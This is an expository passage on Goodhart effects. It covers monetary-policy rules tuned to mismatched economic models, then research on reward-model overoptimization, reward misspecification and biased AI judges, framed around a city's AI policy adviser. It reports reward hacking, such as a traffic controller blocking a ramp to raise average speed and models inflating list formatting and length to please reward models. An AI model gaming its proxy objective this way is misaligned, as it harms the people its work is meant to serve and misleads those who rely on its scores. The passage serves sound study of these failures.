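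The rule tuned to the backward-looking model performs reasonably well in all the models. Levin and Williams explain this by fault tolerance, which is how slowly the loss rises as a coefficient moves away from its best value. The forward-looking model is very fault tolerant when the central bank cares about output as well as inflation, but in the backward-looking model the loss rises quickly once the smoothing coefficient ρ exceeds 0.75. The damage from tuning a rule to the wrong model therefore depends on both how wrong the model is and how fault tolerant the real economy is.

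### What extra coefficients gain and cost

Because a hill-climbing search has no fixed list of candidates to count, the number of coefficients in the rule can serve as a rough measure of search strength. Each coefficient gives the optimizer another way to exploit the model's peculiarities.

Levin and Williams also computed the best possible rule for each model, without limiting it to three coefficients. In the model each rule was designed for, this improved results only slightly, because the three-coefficient rules were already within 1% to 10% of the best. In other models, the unrestricted rules sometimes did much worse than the simple ones. The mixed model's unrestricted rule had a loss 144% above the best in the forward-looking model, compared with 24% for its simple rule. The forward-looking model's unrestricted rule had a loss 84% above the best in the mixed model, compared with 48%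 for its simple rule. But in the backward-looking model, the mixed model's unrestricted rule did better than its simple rule, with a loss 68% above the best instead of 581%.

The 1998 study by Levin and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off. Going from three coefficients to eight brought a negligible improvement in one small model, and going to twelve brought a visible but modest one in another. When they tested the complicated rules in three other models, the rules performed fairly close to the best simple ones in two and much worse in the third. The paper's abstract criticizes complicated rules more strongly than these results justify.

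*The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) tests interest-rate rules that can respond to forecasts, so the search for the best rule also chooses how far ahead to look. In the Fuhrer–Moore model, where inflation and output change sluggishly, one search chose to respond to output a year ahead. This lowered the loss by about 1% compared with the best rule based on current data. In a small forward-looking model, the same rule's loss was 831% above the benchmark. When the economists fixed the horizons in advance, at one year for inflation and the current quarter for output, a rule tuned to the Fuhrer–Moore model had a loss only 26% above the benchmark in the small model. The likely reason is that output a year ahead is much like output today in a sluggish economy, but is almost unpredictable in the small model.

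In *Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion*, Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland describe how three other economists tried the same 100 rules in two well-known models of the US economy. The best rule in one model had the strongest available response to inflation and a mild response to output, while the best rule in the other had the weakest available response to inflation and the strongest to output. A search in only one model would not have revealed this difference.

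### The Lucas critique

Economists moved from backward-looking to forward-looking models largely because of an argument Robert Lucas published in 1976. A model estimated from past data describes how people behaved under past policies. If the government changes policy, people change their expectations and behaviour, and the estimated relationships may no longer hold.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In some periods, unemployment was low when inflation was high, so a model fitted to those periods implies that a government can create jobs by raising inflation. But suppose unemployment fell because the inflation was a surprise. Firms' prices rose before wages caught up, so they hired more people. Once the government raises inflation on purpose, workers expect it and ask for higher wages from the start, and the extra jobs disappear.

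This is a causal Goodhart effect, because inflation was correlated with employment in the data, but the jobs came from inflation being unexpected. Searching longer within the old model can't correct the mistake, since the model scores every candidate policy using the same broken relationship. The critique also applies to simulated residents, whose reactions come from text about how people behaved under earlier policies.

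Levin and colleagues note that traditional backward-looking models are particularly prone to the Lucas critique. All four models in their 1998 study instead assume rational expectations, so people in the models adjust their expectations to each new rule. Even so, they excluded rules that move interest rates wildly, partly because such policies are so unlike those in the data that the models' estimated coefficients would probably not hold.

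Models with rational expectations address Lucas's objection by making a strong assumption, that people understand the economy and believe the central bank will stick to its rule. If that assumption is wrong, every model that makes it shares the error.

### Agreement among related models

The four models in the 1998 study differed in detail but were not fully independent. The Fuhrer–Moore model had a single equation for total spending, while the Federal Reserve staff's model had more than a dozen. But one of the small models used wage and price equations from Fuhrer's work, and its spending equations resembled those in Taylor's model of several countries.

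Levin and colleagues took two first-difference rules tuned to the Federal Reserve staff's model and tested them in the other three models. In the Fuhrer–Moore model, one rule's loss was 16% higher than that of the best simple rule, and the other's was 29% higher. In the remaining two models, the rules' losses were at most about 5% higher. The best simple rules in all four models had ρ close to 1, and the economists concluded that rules with heavy smoothing were robust.

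The economist Thomas Sargent warned in 1999 that such comforting results might mainly reflect how similar the models were. Rudebusch and Svensson then found that first-difference rules, which had done well in all four earlier models, typically made their backward-looking model unstable.

Levin and Williams's results give a rough measure of how much this kind of similarity between models matters. They tuned 18 rules, one to the forward-looking model and one to the mixed model for each of nine combinations of weights in which the bank cared about output. When they tested each rule in the other of these two models, its loss was between 20% and 84% above the best. In the backward-looking model, 13 of the 18 rules were unstable, and the other five had losses between 110% and 581% above the best.

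Rational expectations alone don't guarantee that a rule will transfer to another model, as the 831% loss showed. In *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, Taylor and Wieland (2009) compared three forward-looking models. The models predicted similar effects from a surprise change in interest rates, but the best rules differed widely between them, and rules with smoothing did not transfer well.

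None of these studies had an AI adviser, but the 2003 paper on forecasts contains a close parallel. A central bank that follows a forecast-based rule needs a model to make the forecasts. Levin and colleagues tested rules with forecasts from the true model of the economy, then with forecasts from the same mistaken model that had produced the rule. Using the mistaken model for both the rule and the forecasts made the result worse in 13 of the 19 cases that allow a comparison. For one rule that gave inflation and output equal weight, the loss rose from 3% above the benchmark to 32%. In one pair of models, though, it consistently reduced the loss, and no loss with the mistaken model's forecasts was more than 50% above the benchmark.

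### Choosing a rule across several models

As a remedy, Levin and Williams searched for the three-coefficient rule with the lowest average loss across their three models. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, that rule had ρ = 0.6. It avoided very large losses in all three models, with a loss 26% above the best in the forward-looking model, 15% above in the mixed model and 12% above in the backward-looking one.

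Averaging across models also removes most of the benefit of fine-tuning a rule. When Levin and Williams allowed six coefficients instead of three, the average loss barely changed, because a detail that helps in one model seldom helps in the others.

Minimizing the worst loss instead of the average worked less well, because the mixed model has high losses under any rule and so largely determined which rule was chosen. The resulting rule's loss was only 10% above the best in the mixed model, but 89% above the best in the backward-looking model. A city that judged each policy by its lowest score across several simulators would have the same problem if one simulator gave every policy a low score.

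No compromise rule worked for a central bank that cared only about inflation and steady interest rates (λ = 0, φ = 0.5). Even the rule with the lowest average loss had losses 38% to 127% above the lowest achievable in each model. In the backward-looking model, the bank can affect inflation only through output, so it has to respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two models, it can also influence inflation through expectations, and it does best when it barely responds to the output gap.

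Levin and Williams then tested the average rule in five models that had not been used to choose it. For the bank with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the loss was between 5% and 52% above the best, and about 50% above in three of the five models. They called the performance "reasonable (although not stellar)". The 5% came from a modified version of the backward-looking model used in the search. Rules chosen by averaging over three models may therefore perform better in those models than in others.

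Varying the details of one model can't replace using different models. Levin and Williams discuss earlier work that allowed for uncertainty about the forward-looking model's coefficients. This led to rules with even more smoothing, which are unstable in the backward-looking model. Rerunning one simulated population with slightly different settings has the same weakness, because every run keeps the same basic assumptions.

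### When every model shares an assumption

Averaging over economic models, like averaging over AI judges, leaves their shared mistakes in place. The 2003 paper on forecasts averaged over five models. For a bank that gave output a third of the weight of inflation, the best rule was no more than 19% above the benchmark in any of them. But all five models assumed rational expectations, and the rule's smoothing was high, with ρ = 0.97. The best rule from the three-model average that included a backward-looking economy had ρ = 0.6. The two searches differed in other ways too, but smoothing close to 1 tends to make the backward-looking model unstable.

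Later work with more models has confirmed this. Cochrane and colleagues used seven models from the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, a public collection that lets researchers run the same policy rule in different economic models, to test rules that the Federal Reserve lists in its regular reports. Of the four rules they compared, a first-difference rule gave the steadiest inflation in five of the six forward-looking models, but it made the only backward-looking model unstable. The best four-coefficient rules in one leading forward-looking model had slightly more smoothing than a first-difference rule, and would make the backward-looking model unstable too. A majority vote among the seven models would have favoured the first-difference rule for controlling inflation, and adding more forward-looking models would only have increased the majority.

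Taylor's 1993 rule, which has no smoothing, was stable in all seven models. Cochrane and colleagues explain that the rule stops inflation from spiralling in the backward-looking model. In forward-looking models, several paths for inflation could be consistent with people's expectations, and the rule leaves only one. A policy that works for different reasons under rival assumptions is less exposed to an error in any one of them.

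For both families of models, the calculations in all these studies assumed that the bank could set interest rates below zero whenever the rule called for it and that it knew the output gap accurately. The economists knew that both were simplifications. The Federal Reserve's interest rate fell to nearly zero in December 2008 and stayed there until December 2015. None of the rankings covered that situation, and averaging over more of these models would not have shown how the rules would perform in it.

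## Pushing one reward model until quality falls

The economists ran each search until it found the best rule, so their results show little about what happens before that point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the whole process for language models. They optimized answers harder and harder against a reward model and tracked the answers' quality. Quality rose, levelled off and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. Overoptimization is the final stage, in which true value falls as the proxy score rises.

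### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring this curve with human raters would take a vast number of judgements, because the differences are small and every level of optimization needs its own ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its score as the truth.

A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's choices. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the city example, a proxy corresponds to the simulated population and the gold model to the real tenants.

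The researchers then optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one proxy at a time. They used best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 30, the top answer was a sentence about stirring liquids, and among 100, it was a description of a tornado. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 and then 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 and then −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

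### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

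The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/2β, and the gain there is α²/4β. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the same method puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

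The last column below is an illustration. It assumes a proxy whose quality peaks at 100 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 56% |

If the city generates ten times as many drafts as it needs to reach peak quality, it loses only 8% of the gain, and it would need about 5 million drafts to lose the whole gain. Quality falls this slowly under best-of-n because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a developer who trains an adviser to write high-scoring drafts can overshoot the peak much further.

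Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new results well. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, but that score kept climbing roughly in proportion to d. A developer who watches only the proxy's score therefore gets no sign that quality has peaked.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because quality would keep rising if noise were the only error, as in the city's Gaussian example. Heavy-tailed errors could cause a fall, but Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

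### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were safer to optimize against. As they grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A city would likewise gain more from surveying new tenants than from training its simulator longer on an old survey.

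The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization. But its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The evidence is weak because only two sizes were tested, but it gives no reason to think that a city could search a flawed simulator more safely by using a better adviser.

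In these experiments, the usual KL penalty in training raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping training earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a KL penalty limits how far a model overshoots the peak, but finding the peak still takes judgements from outside the proxy.

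KL divergence is also a poor way to compare search strength between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so a safe limit in nats for one method is a poor guide to the safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

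A developer can also collect new judgements as the search goes on and retrain the proxy with them. If k equal rounds of reinforcement learning cover a total distance d, the formula predicts a final gold score higher by

βd log k

than a single round would give. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The extra gain comes entirely from the β term, so new rounds would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the ordinary selection of noise.

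### Later measurements

Some newer training methods have no separate reward model and instead train the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset.

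Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting points. When the researchers let models move far, the best results came after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a curve of the best-of-n type fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

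The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. This conflicts less with Gao's result on model size than it seems to, because in direct training one network both generates the answers and implicitly scores them, so enlarging the network also enlarges the proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data, which constrain a model only weakly. If the data contain only two answers, and each beats the other once, a model that gives each a 50% chance fits the data perfectly. A model that always gives a third answer, which no one has judged, fits equally well, because the training objective compares only the first two. Measuring how accurately a model predicts preferences, a usual check, didn't expose the problem, because among models of the same size that accuracy had no discernible relationship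 with the quality of the summaries.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, supply something the 2022 experiments lacked, a formula for the amount of data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. With little data, a harder search brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. With a weak search, extra data go unused.

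Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the best result from searches of up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M and log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak quality. For the two larger proxies, the square-root form predicted significantly better. It also fitted well when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

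Under this formula, additional data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 25%. The theory also implies that K should grow with log M. For best-of-n, the number of candidates worth searching therefore grows somewhere between the square root of the number of comparisons and the number itself. A city that doubles the size of its tenant survey could search at most about twice as many drafts.

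The proof assumes that true quality is independent and normally distributed across answers. Gold scores in the experiment were somewhat skewed, but the formula still fitted. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the formula with human judges or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Pandemic and traffic rules

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied tasks closer to public policy than answering chat questions, including traffic control and pandemic response. They used reinforcement learning to train controllers, programs that choose actions in a simulation, on deliberately flawed scores. They then made the controllers more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, giving them finer control or reducing the noise in their observations.

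In the traffic task, a few automated cars influence the flow of human-driven cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the flawed score is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But a capable enough controller stops its car on the ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Average speed rises because cars already on the highway no longer have to slow down for merging traffic, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

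The pandemic controller sets the level of lockdown in response to test results. Its flawed score omits the political damage from restrictions, which the true score includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this kind of omission, where the optimizer sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out.

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed scores, and five of them led more capable controllers to do worse on the true score. In four of those five, the true score dropped suddenly when controllers passed some threshold of capability and switched to a different kind of behaviour. Gao's smooth curves are therefore an unreliable guide to how much warning a city would get. A weak adviser could do well in a test, and the next version could still find the equivalent of blocking the ramp.

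Pan and colleagues' finding seems to contradict that of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger model did not overoptimize more. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues let each controller optimize as far as it could. Capability may matter mainly because it lets a search go further.

The flawed and true scores were positively correlated in most cases, including harmful ones. A seller of simulated populations would most likely offer a good correlation on familiar behaviour as evidence, but here that correlation did not prevent harm.

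### Keeping the search close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation, r, with the true score over the situations and actions that arise under some reference strategy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a lower true score than the reference strategy does. For a city, the reference could be the schemes that housing departments normally run.

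Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy penalizes the controller for straying from the reference. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the two strategies would take in the same situation, whereas theirs compares how often each combination of situation and action arises overall. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference did. Each dose looked almost normal, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

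They also replace KL with another measure of divergence, χ² (chi-squared), which rises much faster when a controller does something the reference strategy almost never does. With these changes they prove that

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

where both improvements are relative to the reference strategy and in standard deviations. The result requires that the new strategy do nothing that the reference strategy never does.

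In the city example, this bound guarantees an improvement in true value only up to 12 drafts. Half the variance in scores there was error, so r is 0.71, and for best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With 10 drafts, the proxy improves by 1.54 and the term subtracted is 1.46, so the bound guarantees a true improvement of about 0.1. With 100 drafts, the proxy improves by 2.51 but the term subtracted is 4.96, so the bound guarantees no improvement. True value kept rising well past 12 drafts in the example because the errors were normally distributed, but the bound also has to cover errors concentrated in the drafts that a long search finds.

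In experiments, the remedy prevented the disasters. The table gives the median true score over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Strategy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference strategy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the flawed score, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| With a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| With a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 |
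| Trained on the true score | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In traffic, the χ² penalty achieved most of the improvement possible from training on the true score. In the pandemic task, even the best variant of the remedy, at −10.24, achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour rules out unfamiliar good ideas along with bad ones, and the best response to the pandemic presumably differed a lot from anything in the reference strategy, which imitated a mix of hand-written rules and real governments' responses.

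These figures also make the remedy look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report the one with the best true score. A real user can't choose that way without access to the true score. The theory offers a formula for the strength, but it depends on r, the correlation with that same score. A poor choice can greatly lower the true score. In the traffic task, cutting the χ² penalty to a quarter of its best strength lowered it from −1.15 to −54.35.

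On a language-model task, training without a penalty cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to a median of 16.81, and the best χ² penalty to a median of 16.94. The χ² penalty was also more reliable: in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, the χ²-trained models' answers beat the starting model's 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs, while one of the five KL runs fell to 12%. The benefit from KL penalties is compatible with Gao's finding, since stopping earlier on the same curve also avoids the worst of the fall.

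Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on the same assumption. They train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst true score that would still have a correlation of r with the proxy, rather than trusting one proxy and adding a penalty. Across five environments, their method did better than Laidlaw's in this worst case. It also gives a tighter bound on true improvement, but for a best-of-n search the new bound reaches zero at the same number of drafts as the old one. The method still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues point out that the true score could be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference strategy never reaches, because the correlation doesn't constrain it there.

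### When the judge is also a model

When Gao and colleagues extended the search to 30,000 answers for the riddle about holes and water, the proxy chose one that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water into its cavity. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". Most people would prefer "A sponge", but the experiment counted the pothole answer as an improvement.

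The gold model and the proxies all descended from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. If GPT-3's training text led both to overrate a certain kind of answer, the resulting high scores would count as real quality in the experiment. Overoptimization could show up only where a proxy departed from the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, and that their results may not carry over to human judges for this reason.

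The effect on a stopping rule could be large. As an illustration, suppose the gold model's scores peak at 1,000 candidates but reflect only half of the decline, so that β is twice as large for real people. The real peak is then at half the distance d and a quarter of the KL divergence, or about 11 candidates. At 1,000 candidates, where the gold model's scores are highest, people would find the selected answer no better than an unselected one.

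Later studies used different judges, but these were still models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, but the proxies still learned their preferences from the gold model. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true score in their language task, and found that with enough optimization a model could exploit the larger reward model too.

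In the traffic and pandemic studies, the researchers wrote the true score themselves, so they knew exactly what the flawed score left out. But both scores are calculated from the same simulation. If the pandemic simulator overestimates how many people obey a strict lockdown, both scores will be based on too few infections. A controller could then do well on both with restrictions that a real population would ignore.

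## Judges that share pretraining with each other or with the model they judge

The experiments with gold reward models could not reveal errors that the gold model and the proxy shared. To find such errors, researchers need models whose training histories differ in known ways. Reward models are well suited to this because a laboratory can train dozens of them and control what any two have in common.

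### Siblings and strangers

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied both the reward models' pretraining and the strength of the search. They pretrained five language models on the same collection of web text. The models had the same design but different random seeds, which set each model's starting values and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same data for a given task, changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters).

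Some of the 25 reward models came from the same pretraining run. Those from different runs still shared a design, a source of pretraining text and fine-tuning data. All 25 performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation between models of only 0.8 points.

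The differences appeared once the researchers searched for high-scoring summaries. One reward model, the ranker, picked the best of n summaries, and then its siblings and the strangers scored that pick. The table gives average scores for the largest models. A 1-point gap between two summaries means the reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

| Candidates (n) | Ranker's own score | Siblings' score | Strangers' score |
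|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The ranker scores the winner 0.15 points higher than strangers do when there are 2 candidates, and 0.53 points higher when there are 64. Siblings' scores fall roughly halfway between the ranker's and the strangers'. If the strangers were right, a check by a sibling would therefore miss 0.09 points of the ranker's overstatement with 2 candidates and 0.28 points with 64.

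This is close to what the normal-distribution model of the city's search predicts, where error makes up the same share of the winner's apparent advantage however long the search. Here, strangers confirm 76% of the ranker's apparent improvement at every n from 2 to 64, and siblings confirm 89% or 90%. A sibling therefore shares a little over half of the error that a stranger would expose, and the amount it misses grows as the search gets longer.

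Larger models did not close the gap. With 64 summaries, the ranker's score exceeded the strangers' by 0.28 at the smallest size, 0.56 at the middle size and 0.53 at the largest. In a second task, choosing the best of 32 replies from an AI assistant, the gap was 0.33 to 0.36 at all three sizes. Larger siblings were somewhat more useful as checks on summaries. They missed 53% of the exposed error at the largest size, compared with 73% at the smallest.

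All these figures use the scores from unrelated judges as the standard. If all 25 models overrate long summaries, every column of the table contains that error, so the gaps between scores don't reveal it.

### What an ensemble removes

An ensemble combines the scores of several models in the hope that their errors will cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that shared pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and ensembles of five that were pretrained separately. A larger reward model compared the summaries these ensembles chose with unselected ones. With 64 candidates and the largest models in the ensembles, summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five separately pretrained models raised it to 90.0%.

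Models from different pretraining runs do better because averaging does not remove shared errors, and five models from the same run share whatever that run got wrong. The limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for large ensembles depends on what the models have in common, so if a developer changes only the fine-tuning seed, even an ensemble of a thousand models still contains the errors of one pretraining run.

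The advantage of separately pretrained reward models was clearer under reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does. In one comparison with the middle-sized reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the KL penalty to a third, letting the summarizing model move further. The larger reward model's score then fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for training against a single model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for an ensemble that shared pretraining. For a separately pretrained ensemble, it rose from 1.85 to 2.04. Greater diversity let the summarizing model move further before its score began to fall, but did not prevent the fall. With the smallest reward models, the same change lowered the score in all three cases.

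The judge's training also affected how much decline in quality the researchers detected. The larger reward model had learned from the same human preferences as the models in the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as the judge, a Google language model that had not learned from those preferences, they found more cases in which quality fell as training continued.

Some faults persisted even in ensembles of judges that had been pretrained separately. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, but training against the ensemble raised the share in the assistant's answers to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims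 can contain few mistakes. Ensembles brought only small gains in that task, and those with separately pretrained judges did little better than those whose judges shared pretraining.

All members of the ensembles rewarded these habits, so their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a reasonable guide to uncertainty near the training data, but that far from it all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For instance, people in the preference data favored slightly longer summaries. Five reward models can each learn this preference correctly and still give high scores to summaries far longer than anyone wanted.

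### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using siblings alone. Their five reward models had the same pretrained model and the same preference data, and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The researchers tried two cautious ways of combining the scores as well as the plain average. One takes the lowest of the five scores. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

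combined score = average − λ · variance

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. With either method, quality did not fall in a best-of-n search of up to 12,500 candidates. The final answers scored up to about 30% higher than those chosen by single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference data. Selecting answers by the plain average did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

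The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles alone did not stop overoptimization under reinforcement learning. They had to add a KL penalty, though a weight of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped their best-of-n search at 64 candidates, so Coste's evidence about long best-of-n searches is stronger.

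The main disagreement is about what counts as quality. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters both to label the preference data and to judge the results, so their experiment, like that of Gao and colleagues, can't detect the gold model's own errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and looked directly at how the outputs had changed. Coste's result is good evidence that a cautious ensemble of reward models with shared pretraining removes errors that arise by chance in fine-tuning, even in a long search, but it can't show whether the ensemble removes errors that every member learned from the same raters or web pages.

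The city could easily run its simulator five times with different seeds and use the lowest of the five average ratings. This would help guard against chance errors, but not against errors from assumptions that all five runs share.

### Judges that favour their relatives' writing

In the city's loop, the adviser writes the drafts that the simulator rates, so any relation between the two models could raise the scores more directly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this for judge models. The term means a judge's bias towards a model that learned from text written by the judge or a related model.

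Li and colleagues had three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers. Two students answered the same test questions, and the large models that had taught them judged which answer was better. For each student, the researchers calculated

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from the two teachers) / average win rate from the two teachers

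The preference leakage score averages this figure across the two students. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher judges.

The researchers then varied the judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training data. These scores are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and the last column shows what each score would mean for two equally good students.

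| Relation of the training data's author to the judge | Leakage score | Win rate from the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% | 60% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, then answered different prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

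In the second and third rows, the judge's answers trained one small model, whose answers then trained another. The bias barely shrank over the two steps. A developer creates a similar chain by distilling a large model into a cheaper one to simulate residents, then training an adviser on the residents' replies. Sharing a model family with the judge matters much less than direct descent from it. In the fourth row, GPT-4 Turbo judges a student of GPT-4o, and the fifth row uses the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

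A low score does not prove that a judge is unbiased. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each judged their own student and the other's, yet the scores were close to zero (−0.1% for one type of student and 1.7% for another), possibly because the two judges have similar preferences. The measure compares one judge with the other, so a bias they share towards both students cancels out, as shared error did when the city compared its adviser with its simulator.

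Much of the bias seems to depend on the answers' style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their content. In a repeat of the experiment, neutralizing the style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges did no better than guessing at recognizing their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained to tell the three sets of students apart was right 82% of the time. Instructing a judge to set aside its bias is therefore unlikely to work. In a test against human verdicts, this instruction slightly increased GPT-4's bias towards related models, while a statistical correction based on separate examples cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

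How the student learned also made a large difference. Training it to imitate the answers gave the score of 23.6%, training it on the large models' preferences between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and putting four example answers in its prompt gave −2.7%. If the same holds for policy drafts, a city that shows its adviser a few of the simulator's replies runs much less risk than one that fine-tunes the adviser on thousands of them. The score also rose with the share of related text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

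The bias was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as math problems, and stronger for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing. Housing subsidy proposals are closer to the second group.

### Similar mistakes from different companies

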